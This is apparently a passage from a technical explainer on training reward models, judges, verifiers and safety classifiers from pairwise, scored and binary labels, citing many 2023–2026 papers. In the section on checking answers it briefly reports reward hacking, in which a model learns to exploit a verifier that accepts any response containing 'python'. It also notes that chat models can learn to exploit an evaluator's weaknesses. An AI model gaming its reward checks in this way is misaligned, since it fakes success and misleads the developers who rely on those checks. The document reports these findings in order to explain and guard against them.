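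In the boiling-point example, A wins both its comparisons, C wins one of two, and B wins none, so the marks recover the right order. But a response's marks also depend on its opponents. Suppose the dataset contained only "A over C" and "B over a response claiming 150 °C". B would then have better marks than C, even though B is wrong and C is right. Bradley-Terry would not determine the order of B and C. The problem should be smaller when both responses in each comparison are random samples from the same model, because then no response is systematically compared with weaker ones.

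Sun and colleagues tested the idea in more than 12,000 experimental setups. They varied the language model that wrote the responses, the dataset, the sampling method, the number of labels and the share of wrong labels. They used existing reward models instead of human annotators to provide the labels, and also to evaluate each new model by scoring the response it picked out of 500.

Classifiers did better than Bradley-Terry overall, across datasets of 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Their performance also fell less as the share of wrong labels rose from about 5% to 38%, though Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human preference data is probably often noisier than that, given how much annotators disagree, which would favour the classifiers. However, all the reward models in the study were small neural networks or decision trees that worked from embeddings,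 which are fixed numerical summaries of the text. The result may not hold for the usual practice of training the whole language model.

Order is enough to pick the best of 500 responses, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores. Suppose a model can either always give C, or give A half the time and B half the time. If A scores 2.0, C scores 1.0 and B scores −1.5, the mixture averages 0.25, so always giving C is better. Raising A's score to 10 preserves the order, but the mixture then averages 4.25, and training would favour a model that is wrong half the time. The experiments tested only best-of-N selection, so they don't show how much this matters in practice.

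Sun and colleagues also had the simulated annotators compare responses to different prompts. This improved the reward models, mainly when two responses to the same prompt were too similar for a comparison to provide much information. Comparisons across prompts would also put scores for different prompts on the same scale, leaving one unknown constant for the whole dataset instead of one for each prompt. A simulated annotator can make these comparisons by looking up two scores, but people may struggle to judge, for example, whether a poem is better than an explanation of boiling water.

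### Scoring separately or comparing jointly

The losses so far all train a model that reads one response at a time. The same labels can also train a model that reads both together. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did both for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The separate scorer uses the standard Bradley-Terry loss:

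loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The joint model outputs a single number, s, for a pair of responses in a given order:

loss = −t × log σ(s(first, second)) − (1 − t) × log(1 − σ(s(first, second)))

Here t is 1 if the first response is better and 0 if the second is. The better response appears in either position at random, so the model can't learn to rely on position.

The first formula scores each response separately and then subtracts the scores. In the second, the model computes s from both texts together, so it can detect that one response contradicts the other or leaves something out. It can also represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which separate scores can't, but it can't score A alone.

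Meta trained both kinds of model, the joint model and the separate scorer, from Llama 3.1 70B on pairs that three annotators had each judged. On test pairs where all three agreed, both models were right about 67% of the time before this training. Afterward, the joint model was right 72.1–72.9% of the time and the separate scorer 70.6–71.0%, depending on which version of the labels they learned from. On test pairs labeled by one randomly chosen annotator, the trained models were right 59–62% of the time and the untrained ones 59%, so noisy test labels hid most of the improvement. Meta used the separate scorer to guide reinforcement learning, even though it was less accurate. It used both models to compare each new version of the chat model with the previous one, partly because a chat model is less likely to have learned to exploit the weaknesses of both.

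The gap was wider in a very different task, improving the vehicles in computer-generated driving videos. In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report that their joint model reached 95% accuracy on test pairs, against 91% for a separate scorer. Both models learned from pairs, so the result concerns how the evaluator reads the images and doesn't show that pairs are better training labels than scores. The labels were also unusually clean, because Zhang and colleagues made better and worse versions of the same vehicle by giving the video generator more or less guidance, without using human opinions.

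The separate scorer was also handicapped because its scores could only run from 0 to 1. The gap between two images' scores could therefore never exceed 1, and its predicted probability could never exceed 0.73. It could still rank two images correctly, but the loss would keep pushing scores towards the ends of the scale even for easy pairs. This design choice may explain some of the four-point difference.

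### What joint comparison costs

Zhang and colleagues generated 16 candidate videos at a time. Ranking 16 responses takes 16 calls if the evaluator scores each one separately. Comparing every pair takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 calls, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders. With 32 responses, separate scoring takes 32 calls and comparing every pair takes 496, or 992 in both orders. Each comparison also requires reading two responses instead of one, so switching from scoring to comparing increases the amount of text by a larger factor than the number of calls.

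The design of the evaluator can reduce the computation that comparisons require. In *ReinDriveGen*, a large image network processes each picture separately, and a small final component combines the results. The large network's output for each picture can therefore be computed once and reused in every comparison. A language model that reads two responses in one prompt has to process most of the text again for each new pair.

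*ReinDriveGen* turns the comparisons into rewards by counting wins. A candidate video gets credit for beating another only if the model is more than 85% confident, and its reward is the share of the other 15 candidates that it beats. This reward is meaningful only within the group, because a mediocre video can win often against poor ones. So Zhang and colleagues had to compare the improved generator with the original on the same scenes to check whether training was working.

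Comparing each response with one fixed reference answer requires fewer comparisons, only 16 for 16 responses. Yang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* to train a small general-purpose language model. They rewarded a response if it beat the reference and gave it no reward if it lost. The drawback is that all responses that beat the reference get the same reward, however much they differ.

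### Making the answer independent of the order

Swapping two responses changes nothing for a separate scorer except the sign of the gap. A joint model has no such guarantee and may prefer whichever response comes first. *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* addresses this during training with a penalty for inconsistent answers. The model predicts a score difference, d, for each pair in both orders, and the penalty is:

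(d(A, C) + d(C, A))²

If the model predicts 1.0 for A followed by C, it should predict −1.0 for C followed by A, which makes the penalty zero. If it predicts −0.4 instead, the penalty is 0.36. A model that favours the first position and predicts 1.0 for both orders gets a penalty of 4. A model could avoid the penalty by always predicting zero, so the penalty works only alongside the main loss, which requires the model to tell the responses apart.

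The penalty reduces inconsistency but doesn't rule it out. *ReinDriveGen* does rule it out, by computing an output for each order and using half the difference:

P(1 beats 2) = σ((s(1, 2) − s(2, 1)) / 2)

Swapping the images reverses the sign inside the sigmoid, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. Any constant preference for the first position cancels out. But the final component has to run twice for each pair.

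The Nanbeige team trained its language model first with a separate scorer and then with a joint scorer. The model's score on Arena-Hard V2, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 60.2 to 66.6 in the first stage and to 73.8 in the second. Its score on a coding benchmark rose by 4.0 points in the first stage and fell by 0.4 in the second. These results show that the two kinds of evaluator can work in sequence, but not which is better, because the joint scorer learned from different data and the team reports no run in which the separate scorer guided both stages.

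### Where comparisons work and where they fail

Comparisons suit any use in which responses to the same prompt are judged against each other. The missing zero point does no harm in best-of-N sampling, because adding a constant to every score leaves the same response on top. It also does no harm in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each one for exceeding the group's average score. A, C and B average 0.5, so their scores relative to the group are +1.5, +0.5 and −2.0, and these would not change if every score were 10 points higher. Both Meta and the Nanbeige team used GRPO with separate scorers trained on preferences.

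The scores are still only estimates, and training a model too hard on them can make it worse in practice. One version of Meta's chat model beat its predecessor in 70.7% of cases according to a reward model trained on user conversations. In a live test, however, the company's measure of user engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. The team then decided to treat any win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

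Comparisons are much less useful when all the responses are bad, because the loss raises the score of the less bad one and the label doesn't show that both are wrong. Discarding ties can remove such cases from the data. In the legal dataset, some questions had no answer in the documents provided, and the right response was to decline. If both responses tried to answer such a question, the pair counted as a tie, so the reward model never saw it.

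Whether a developer should include pairs of bad responses depends on whether the pairs will train a language model directly or train an evaluator. *AIR* (2025) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. When the gaps between ratings were similar, pairs whose better response was rated at least 8 produced models that scored 9.35 points higher on average than pairs whose better response was rated at most 6. This makes sense because DPO teaches the model to write more like the preferred response. Zhang and colleagues, who were training an evaluator, deliberately added pairs in which both images were badly distorted, because a video generator produces poor results early in reinforcement learning and the evaluator has to tell which of them are less poor.

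Comparisons are also not enough when a developer needs a pass mark. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a Bradley-Terry score is not the probability that a response is correct, so a safety filter needs an extra step to convert scores into probabilities. That step requires labels of another kind, such as responses marked acceptable or unacceptable. Some developers apply a cut-off anyway. Meta, for example, selects training examples by taking the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and keeping it only if its score exceeds a preset threshold. This may work as a rough filter, but nothing in the loss makes a particular score mean "good enough", or mean the same thing for two different prompts.

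Pairwise comparisons alone can't give scores an absolute meaning, so *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds absolute labels to the pairs. Its model predicts how likely a response is to deserve each rating on a fixed scale, and annotations of "good", "normal" or "bad" place each response in part of that scale. The labels gave the scores an absolute meaning with little or no loss in ranking ability. Average accuracy across four benchmarks changed by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on the size of the model.

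## Training on direct scores

Unlike a comparison, a direct score gives a response a position on a scale that can mean the same thing for every prompt. *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Lukasik, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to teach a language model to produce scores. A developer can add a separate output that predicts a number, or train the model to write the score as text.

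### A separate numeric output

The first method can use the same architecture as a Bradley-Terry reward model, with a small final layer that outputs a number, r. Only the loss changes. If the annotator's score is y, the loss is the squared error:

loss = (r − y)²

The partly trained reward model described earlier scored A at 2.0, C at 1.0 and B at −1.5. Its Bradley-Terry losses were already small because the order was right, but its squared errors against the labels 5, 4 and 1 are 9, 9 and 6.25. Training would raise all three scores until they matched the labels, so the labels fix the zero point of the scale.

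When annotators disagree about a response, the output that minimizes squared error is the average of their scores. If half of them give the response a 5 and half give it a 1, that output is 3, even though no annotator chose it.

The final layer can also output several numbers, one for each attribute, with a loss that adds up their squared errors. Suppose annotators score correctness and explanation separately, and give A 5 and 5, B 1 and 3, and C 5 and 1. These labels show that C lost a point for its explanation, which is not clear from its overall score of 4. But reinforcement learning usually needs one number, so the developer has to combine the scores in a weighted average. If correctness counts for three quarters of the total, C gets 4.0 and B gets 1.5. If it counts for one quarter, C gets 2.0 and B gets 2.5, so B scores higher even though its answer is wrong. The developer can change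 the weights without collecting new labels.

### A score written as text

A judge that writes its score usually learns with cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. The loss for a score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. The probabilities of the other scores don't enter the formula, so it makes no difference how far they are from the truth. Suppose the correct score is 5 and the model gives it a probability of one half:

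| Where the other half goes | Cross-entropy | Mean score | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 3.0 | 4.00 |

A model can still learn about the distances between scores from many such labels. If annotators often give similar responses a 4 and never a 1, cross-entropy teaches the model to put its remaining probability on 4. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-Based Regression*, found that models trained with cross-entropy to write numbers did as well on standard regression tasks as models with ordinary numeric outputs. The case for a loss that accounts for distance therefore depends on whether it helps with the data developers have.

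### Regression-aware fine-tuning

Lukasik and colleagues keep the written score but change the loss. During training, they multiply each possible score, k, by its probability, p(k), add up the results to get the mean score, and apply the squared error to that mean:

loss = (Σ k × p(k) − y)²

*TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) extended this method to judges that write a critique before the score. Its loss adds ordinary cross-entropy on the critique and the score to the squared error. Cross-entropy heavily penalises some errors that squared error misses. If the correct score is 3 and the model puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5, the mean is 3 and the squared error is zero, even though the model gives the correct score no probability.

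The critiques caused a second problem, because GPT-4 wrote the ones in the training data but a finished judge bases its score on its own critique. After one round of training, the judge's typical error on the training examples was 0.12 points when given GPT-4's critiques and 0.63 when given its own. Chiang and colleagues therefore had this judge write new critiques for the roughly 100,000 examples, kept the original scores, and trained a fresh copy of the starting model on them. The new judge's error was 0.45 with either the training critiques or its own.

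They tested the judges on four datasets using Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores follow a straight line exactly and 0 when they have no linear relation. These are the averages for judges built from Mistral 7B:

| Training loss | Source of training critiques | Score used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | Written score | 0.488 |
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4 | Written score | 0.557 |
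| Squared error of the mean | None | Mean | 0.623 |
| Both losses | GPT-4 | Mean | 0.556 |
| Cross-entropy | The judge's first version | Written score | 0.521 |
| Cross-entropy | The judge's first version | Mean | 0.617 |
| Both losses | The judge's first version | Mean | 0.650 |

The last three rows use the same critiques. Switching from the written score to the mean raised the correlation by 0.096 with no change in training, while the new loss added only 0.033. A developer who already has a judge trained with cross-entropy may therefore get much of the benefit by using the mean instead of the written score.

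All the judges did much better on the test set that resembled their training data. The best one reached 0.931 on that set and between 0.518 and 0.593 on the other three test sets. GPT-4 had generated the training responses and their scores, so the judge learned to reproduce GPT-4's scoring on material like its training data much better than it learned to score in general.

*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, where the judge tries different critiques and training reinforces the ones that lead to good scores. The usual reward is 1 for an exactly correct score and 0 otherwise, so a 4 earns no more than a 1 when the true score is 5. Rewarding the written score according to its squared error didn't help, because many critiques already led to the right score and so earned identical rewards. The average correlation was 0.634 with this reward,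 0.641 with the exact-match reward and 0.632 before reinforcement learning.

*REAL* bases the reward on the mean instead. Suppose one critique leads the judge to put a probability of 0.9 on a score of 5 and 0.1 on 4, for a mean of 4.9, and another leads it to put 0.8 and 0.2, for a mean of 4.8. The judge would write "5" both times, but the first critique now gets a higher reward. This raised the correlation to 0.679, or 0.660 without the added cross-entropy term. All of the gain came on the three less familiar test sets. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the method reached 0.710 and regression-aware fine-tuning alone reached 0.626, though the experiment didn't include *TRACT* or ordinary reinforcement learning at that size.

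### Reading the whole distribution

A developer can take the mean from any judge whose probabilities are available, even one that never trained on scores. Suppose a judge puts 0.5 on 5, 0.3 on 4 and 0.2 on 1. The most likely score is 5, but the mean is:

0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.9

If the probabilities are right, guessing 5 gives an expected squared error of 3.5, and guessing 3.9 gives 2.29. When the probabilities aren't available, a developer can sample several scores and average them. *RELISH* (2026) estimates the mean from 16 samples when it implements this method as a baseline.

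Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using a judge's most likely score with using the mean of its score distribution, across four judges and two sets of human preferences. The mean identified the preferred response more accurately in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 9, without a critique, its accuracy on RewardBench was 84.0% with the most likely score and 88.0% with the mean. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.2% and 79.3%.

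Most of the benefit of using the mean score probably comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs and Llama's on 35%, and the mean picked the right response in about 70% of those cases. On a scale from 1 to 99, the most likely scores still tied on 20% and 24% of pairs.

The mean also discards information. A judge that puts a probability of 0.9 on a score of 4 and 0.1 on a score of 3 gives a mean of 3.9, the same as the judge that saw a one-in-five chance of a terrible response. Wang and colleagues tried subtracting a measure of how far scores might fall below the mean, which lowers the result to about 3.6 for the response with the 0.9/0.1 split and about 2.6 for the one that might be terrible. This adjustment raised accuracy on RewardBench by about half a percentage point for both GPT-4o and Llama.

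Writing a critique first often made the mean less useful. Llama's accuracy with the mean fell from 79.3% to 72.7% when it wrote one, and across the scoring experiments the judges did better without a critique in 30 of 40 cases. After writing a critique, a judge tends to put nearly all its probability on one score, so the mean adds little to the written score. In *TRACT*, by contrast, critiques raised the correlation from 0.623 to 0.650, but only after the judge had trained on critiques like its own. Wang and colleagues tested four judges from 2024, none of which had been trained to score this way.

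The method also fails with some judges. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) asked judges for a score from 1 to 10 and tested on ten benchmarks whether preferred responses scored higher. Using the mean raised average accuracy from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 74% to 80% for Phi-4, but lowered it from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B. Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge, didn't follow the instruction to output only a score, so the method produced nothing usable. Developers should therefore check the mean against some labelled pairs before relying on it.

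### Scores from internal activations

A judge's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while reading a response, may contain information that its written score doesn't. A developer can extract this information without changing the judge by training a *probe*, a small model that predicts a label from the activations.

For Qwen3 14B, whose mean scores were poor, Girrbach and colleagues used a probe that ordered pairs of responses with 78% accuracy. But the probe's outputs correlated less well with reference scores than the model's written scores did, averaging 0.48 against 0.53. The probe had been trained on preferred and rejected responses, which probably pushed its outputs towards the extremes.

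In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained probes on experts' ratings. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 scored 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and criterion, a probe agreed with the experts more closely than the judge's own score did. For Gemma on coherence, agreement rose from 0.500 to 0.681, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

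The largest gain was on fluency, where Gemma's own scores had an agreement of −0.419 with the experts and the probe reached 0.558. The judge was instructed to look for formatting problems, and every summary in the dataset was in lower case, which may partly explain the gain. If a judge takes two points off every summary for this, it can rank them perfectly and still have negative agreement with the experts, because this statistic compares the scores themselves. A probe can learn to correct such an offset from the expert ratings. Haldar and colleagues therefore gave the judge's output the same kind of training, which improved it but left it behind the probe.

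Probing a judge's activations doesn't always help. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) found large gains from probes when judges compared two responses, especially on a benchmark where the worse response looks better on the surface. Probes gave no advantage on two tasks where the judge scored one response against a rubric. Among the comparison benchmarks, gains were larger where response length alone predicted the human label well. This suggests probes recover judgements that surface features had overridden, and length has less influence when there is no second response to compare with.

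### Saying what each score means

A rubric for direct scoring can describe every point on the scale. For the boiling-point question, it might define 5 as "correct temperature with an explanation", 4 as "correct temperature only", 3 as "below 100 °C, but no figure given", 2 as "a wrong figure below 100 °C" and 1 as "100 °C or above". C then earns a 4 because it gives only the correct temperature, and an annotator who dislikes short answers has no grounds to give it a 2. The Feedback Collection, the dataset used in *TRACT* and *REAL*, has about 1,000 rubrics, so a judge trained on it learns to apply whichever rubric it receives.

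Some rubrics describe only a few points on the scale. For images, Bai and colleagues define 0 as completely unusable, 5 as partially usable and 8 as generally usable with minor defects, and leave the judge to place other scores between them. Such a rubric is quicker to write, but two annotators could easily disagree about whether an image deserves a 6 or a 7. But more detail doesn't guarantee better labels, as the instruction about formatting suggests.

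### What goes wrong with scales

Annotators can agree on quality and still use the scale differently. Suppose a generous annotator would give response A a 5 and response B a 4, while a strict one would give them a 4 and a 3. If the generous annotator scores only B and the strict one scores only A, both responses get a 4 and the preference for A is lost. A pairwise comparison avoids this problem because one annotator judges both responses by the same standard. To detect differences in scale use, a developer can have several annotators score the same responses and check whether their averages differ while their rankings agree. Subtracting each annotator's average from their scores corrects a constant difference, but only if the annotators saw a similar mix of responses. Otherwise, it also removes real differences in quality.

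Annotators may also fail to separate attributes. On the summaries that Haldar and colleagues used, crowd workers gave almost interchangeable scores for all four criteria, while experts distinguished between them. A reward model trained on scores that rise and fall together like this would learn to predict the same general opinion of a summary with each of its four outputs.

Scores also bunch at a few values, which can be seen by counting how often each score appears. Girrbach and colleagues found that some judges gave even the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.3 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same score in another 42.5%. Bunched labels can make a useless evaluator look accurate. If 80% of the labels are 4, with 10% each at 3 and 5, a model that always outputs 4 has an average squared error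 of only 0.2. A developer should compare the evaluator's error with that of a constant guess. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem in their image-editing data by including fewer of the highest- and lowest-scoring examples and more from the middle.

A judge can also give the same response different scores on different runs. Girrbach and colleagues used random sampling to collect ten scores per response from each of twelve judges. The most consistent judges gave their most common score for a response 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%. Calculating the mean from the judge's probabilities for each score removes this variation if the judge writes no critique.

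Drift between labelling rounds is harder to see, because a fall in the average score could mean stricter annotators or worse responses. Including some old responses in every round helps distinguish the two. If fifty responses averaged 3.9 in March and the same fifty average 3.5 in June, the scoring standard has changed. Without this check, an evaluator trained on both rounds learns a mixture of the two standards. If the June prompts were mostly about medicine, it may also learn that medical answers deserve lower scores. Replacing the model that supplies the labels can cause the same shift suddenly.

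### Scores first, then pairs

Even careful scores can miss small differences. Two edited images may both follow the instruction and get an 8, although the edit blends into the scene better in one of them. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai and colleagues address this by training a judge on scores and then on pairs. The judge still scores each image separately. It writes a checklist for the case, marks each item pass or fail, summarises the results and gives a score from 0 to 10.

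The first stage used about 48,000 scored examples, which human experts and a teacher model annotated together. The second used about 4,000 pairs and the fixed-margin reward that Bai and colleagues adopted in place of Bradley-Terry. The judge evaluated each image in a pair eight times without seeing the other image. This table gives the judge's accuracy on two tasks from the benchmark MMRB2. For image generation, a tie counts as half right.

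| Stage | Image generation | Image editing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5% | 30.9% |
| After scores | 62.8% | 53.0% |
| After scores and pairs | 63.9% | 58.2% |

The scored examples brought most of the improvement, but there were twelve times as many of them, so the result doesn't show which kind of label is more useful per example. Because the editing pairs came from data already collected for the first stage, part of the later gain may come from using existing labels differently rather than from new information. On image generation, the share of tied pairs fell from 56.6% before training to 20.7% for the finished judge.

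Bai and colleagues kept separate scores because they wanted to use the judge in reinforcement learning, where comparing every pair takes a lot of computation. They also found small models unreliable at comparison. When they swapped the order of two images, the untrained Qwen3.5-9B changed its choice on 54.7% of pairs, although its accuracy was almost the same in both orders. Such contradictory choices would give the model being trained contradictory rewards.

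Ties matter here too, because if all the images in a GRPO group score 8, the model learns nothing from their quality in that training step. Bai and colleagues trained one image editor with their own judge and another with EditScore, a judge eight times as large. After 300 steps, the spread of scores within a group had fallen by 14.9% with their judge and 50.5% with EditScore. The smaller judge produced an editor about as good as EditScore's, but the wider spread had no clear benefit beyond that in this case.

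### Trends, close calls and pass marks

Direct scores suit a developer who wants to track a product over time. If the prompts, rubric and judge stay the same, the developer can compare this month's average with last month's without keeping the old responses. A judge that always scores half a point too high can still measure the change correctly, although scores bunched near the top leave little room for improvement.

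Direct scores work least well for choosing between good responses of similar quality. If both responses score a 5 on the rubric, the scores don't show which is better, and a difference of 0.1 between two mean scores may reflect the wording of the prompt more than quality. A developer who needs the best answer can use scores to remove the weak ones, then compare the rest directly.

Direct scores also let a developer filter data or responses with one pass mark for every prompt, which can't be done reliably with Bradley-Terry scores. With a pass mark of 4, the developer can add up the judge's probabilities for scores of 4 and above. Checking the mean instead can reject responses that probably deserve to pass. The two responses with a mean of 3.9 would both fail, although the judge gives the first an 80% chance of deserving at least a 4 and the second a 90% chance. The developer can also raise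 the mark to 5 later without new labels, which would be impossible if annotators had recorded only whether each response passed.

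## Training on binary verdicts

A pass mark turns a direct score into a yes or no. Annotators can also record a yes or no directly, and an evaluator trained on such labels learns to estimate the probability of a yes. A developer still has to decide how high that probability must be for a response to pass.

### From a verdict to a probability

The evaluator can output a number, r, as before. The sigmoid function turns r into a probability, p, and the loss is binary cross-entropy:

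loss = −log p, if the label is yes

loss = −log(1 − p), if the label is no

The partly trained model's scores for the boiling-point responses can serve as answers to "Is the temperature correct?":

| Response | r | p | Label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.88 | Yes | 0.13 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.73 | Yes | 0.31 |
| B | −1.5 | 0.18 | No | 0.20 |

Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, but with binary verdicts it would raise B's loss from 0.20 to 8.5. The labels therefore fix the zero point, and a score of 0 means a 50% chance of a yes. If 70% of annotators would pass a response, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.7. But these labels don't keep A's score above C's, and with enough training the predicted probabilities for both move towards 1.

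A judge can also learn the same task by writing its verdict. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. A second version wrote out its reasoning first, and its score was the average probability of "Yes" over 32 attempts. In one example, a solution was wrong because it overlooked the word "each" in a problem about two $10 subscriptions. A classifier with a separate numeric output scored it 0.999, while the reasoning verifier scored it 0.0015. Using the reasoning verifier to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions raised the share of grade-school maths problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

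### Choosing a threshold

The usual threshold for flagging a response as harmful is 0.5, which is right if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If flagging a safe response does 1 unit of damage and missing a harmful one does 9, then for a response with probability p of being harmful, flagging does 1 − p units of damage on average and not flagging does 9p. Flagging therefore does less damage on average whenever p is above 0.1.

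Developers often can't put a number on how bad each kind of mistake is, but they know how many flagged items their reviewers can read, so they can set a classifier's threshold to limit flags. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) use such a limit to compare Iris, a safety classifier from the AI company Reflection, with other models. They set each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe items. With this limit, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses.

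DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that reasons before its verdict, caught only 46.6% of harmful requests at this limit. At the default thresholds, its F1 was 88.5%, close to Iris's 88.8%. F1 combines *precision*, the share of flags that are right, with *recall*, the share of violations caught. Ovalle and colleagues attribute the drop to DeepSeek's probabilities, which cluster near 0 and 1, leaving few useful thresholds. However, Reflection built both the benchmark and the classifier. On public benchmarks filtered to match its policy, the best reasoning model had a slightly higher average F1 than Iris at the default thresholds.

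### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses break a rule. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest makes 45 correct flags and about 47 false ones, so fewer than half of its flags are correct. Its accuracy is still 94.8%, slightly below the 95% of a classifier that never flags anything.

The same classifier looks very different when violations are more or less common:

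| Responses that break the rule | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 450 | 25 | 95% | 92.5% | 50% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% | 94.8% | 95% |
| 5 of 1,000 | 4.5 | 49.75 | 8% | 95.0% | 99.5% |

The *base rate* is the share of responses that break the rule. Many test sets contain about as many violations as safe items, so precision measured on them can be far higher than what reviewers will see in practice. In the middle row, cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision to 83%, whereas catching every violation would raise it only to 51%.

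Rare violations also make training harder, because a model can reach a low loss by predicting a low probability of violation for every example. Developers therefore often balance the classes. Zhang and colleagues always trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The training data for *Shieldstral* (2026), a safety classifier from Mistral AI, contained too few violations, so its developers duplicated them with reworded questions.

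Balancing distorts the model's probabilities, though, because they reflect the share of violations in the training data. If half the training examples are violations but the real base rate is 5%, the odds of a violation are 1 to 1 in training and 1 to 19 in real use, so the model's odds need to be divided by 19. A probability of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1, then becomes odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of 0.32. A developer can apply this correction or choose the threshold on a labelled sample of real conversations, as Ovalle and colleagues recommend.

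### Checking answers

Binary labels suit questions with a definite right answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on such questions, usually with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A simple program, a set of software tests or a trained verifier may check the answers.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checkers' mistakes. Programs that compare a response with a reference answer mostly err by rejecting correct answers, such as "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". On the maths benchmark MATH-500, one such program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

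But simple rules work much less well outside mathematics. They recognised only 35–58% of correct answers to general-science questions. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) therefore uses language models to compare responses with reference answers across many subjects, and uses the models' confidence as the reward.

The effect of random mistakes on training is easy to calculate. A correct answer earns 1 minus the false-negative rate on average, and a wrong answer earns the false-positive rate. The difference between them is:

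signal = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The signal is 0.90 for the program above and 0.50 for the language model. A weaker signal mostly slows learning. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves a signal of 0.20. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, so the formula doesn't predict how much noise a given model can tolerate.

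Verifier mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. On simple arithmetic tasks, a model reached 85.6% accuracy with a clean verifier, but only 0.6% with one that wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python". A verifier can also become less accurate as the model it judges improves. One verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Developers therefore need to retest a verifier during training.

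### Judging a conversation against a policy

Safety classifiers give binary labels based on requirements that differ between companies. Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) reads a written policy along with the conversation. It answers "safe" or "unsafe", then lists any categories violated. The probability of the first word serves as its score. Its dataset contained only 13,997 labelled prompts and responses.

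A model could learn to predict these labels without using the policy. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe". The conversation stays the same, so the model has to use the policy to predict the new label.

*Shieldstral* applies a similar idea to about 54 million examples. Each example pairs a text or image with a single question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" The same text also appears with a question about a related category that it doesn't violate, with the answer "no". This format can combine existing datasets that have incompatible categories, which is one reason the training set is so large.

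Iris learns one fixed policy during training. For each item, it returns 14 scores, one per category, without reading a policy or generating text. The open models in Ovalle and colleagues' comparison used about 2 to 14 times as much computation per item as Iris, but a company with a different policy can't adapt Iris by rewriting a prompt.

Training on several categories, unlike training on a single yes-or-no question, can leave some labels missing. A conversation that an annotator labels as fraud may also involve other illegal activity that nobody marked. Treating every unmarked category as a "no" would teach the classifier some wrong answers and give the rare categories far more negatives than positives. Ovalle and colleagues therefore mark at most one clearly unrelated category as a "no" for each harmful example and leave the other unmarked categories out of the loss.

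### Labels for each step

A wrong final answer doesn't show where the reasoning failed, so a *process reward model* judges each step of a solution instead. PRM800K, an early dataset for training such models, contains human verdicts on the steps of solutions to maths problems. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes how Math-Shepherd later replaced the annotators with an automatic test. The test has a model finish the solution several times from a given step and checks how often the model reaches the right answer.

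These automatic labels can mark a wrong step as correct because the model fixes the mistake later, or a correct step as wrong because the model makes a mistake afterwards (*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, 2026). Human labelling is also difficult because it is unclear what makes a step "correct" once it builds on an error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids this question by defining the label as the position of the first wrong step.

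Step labels are also unbalanced. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. They argue that training on such data makes models accept steps too readily. Qwen-PRM-7B, for example, accepted 95.4% of correct steps on a benchmark but also 69.3% of wrong ones.

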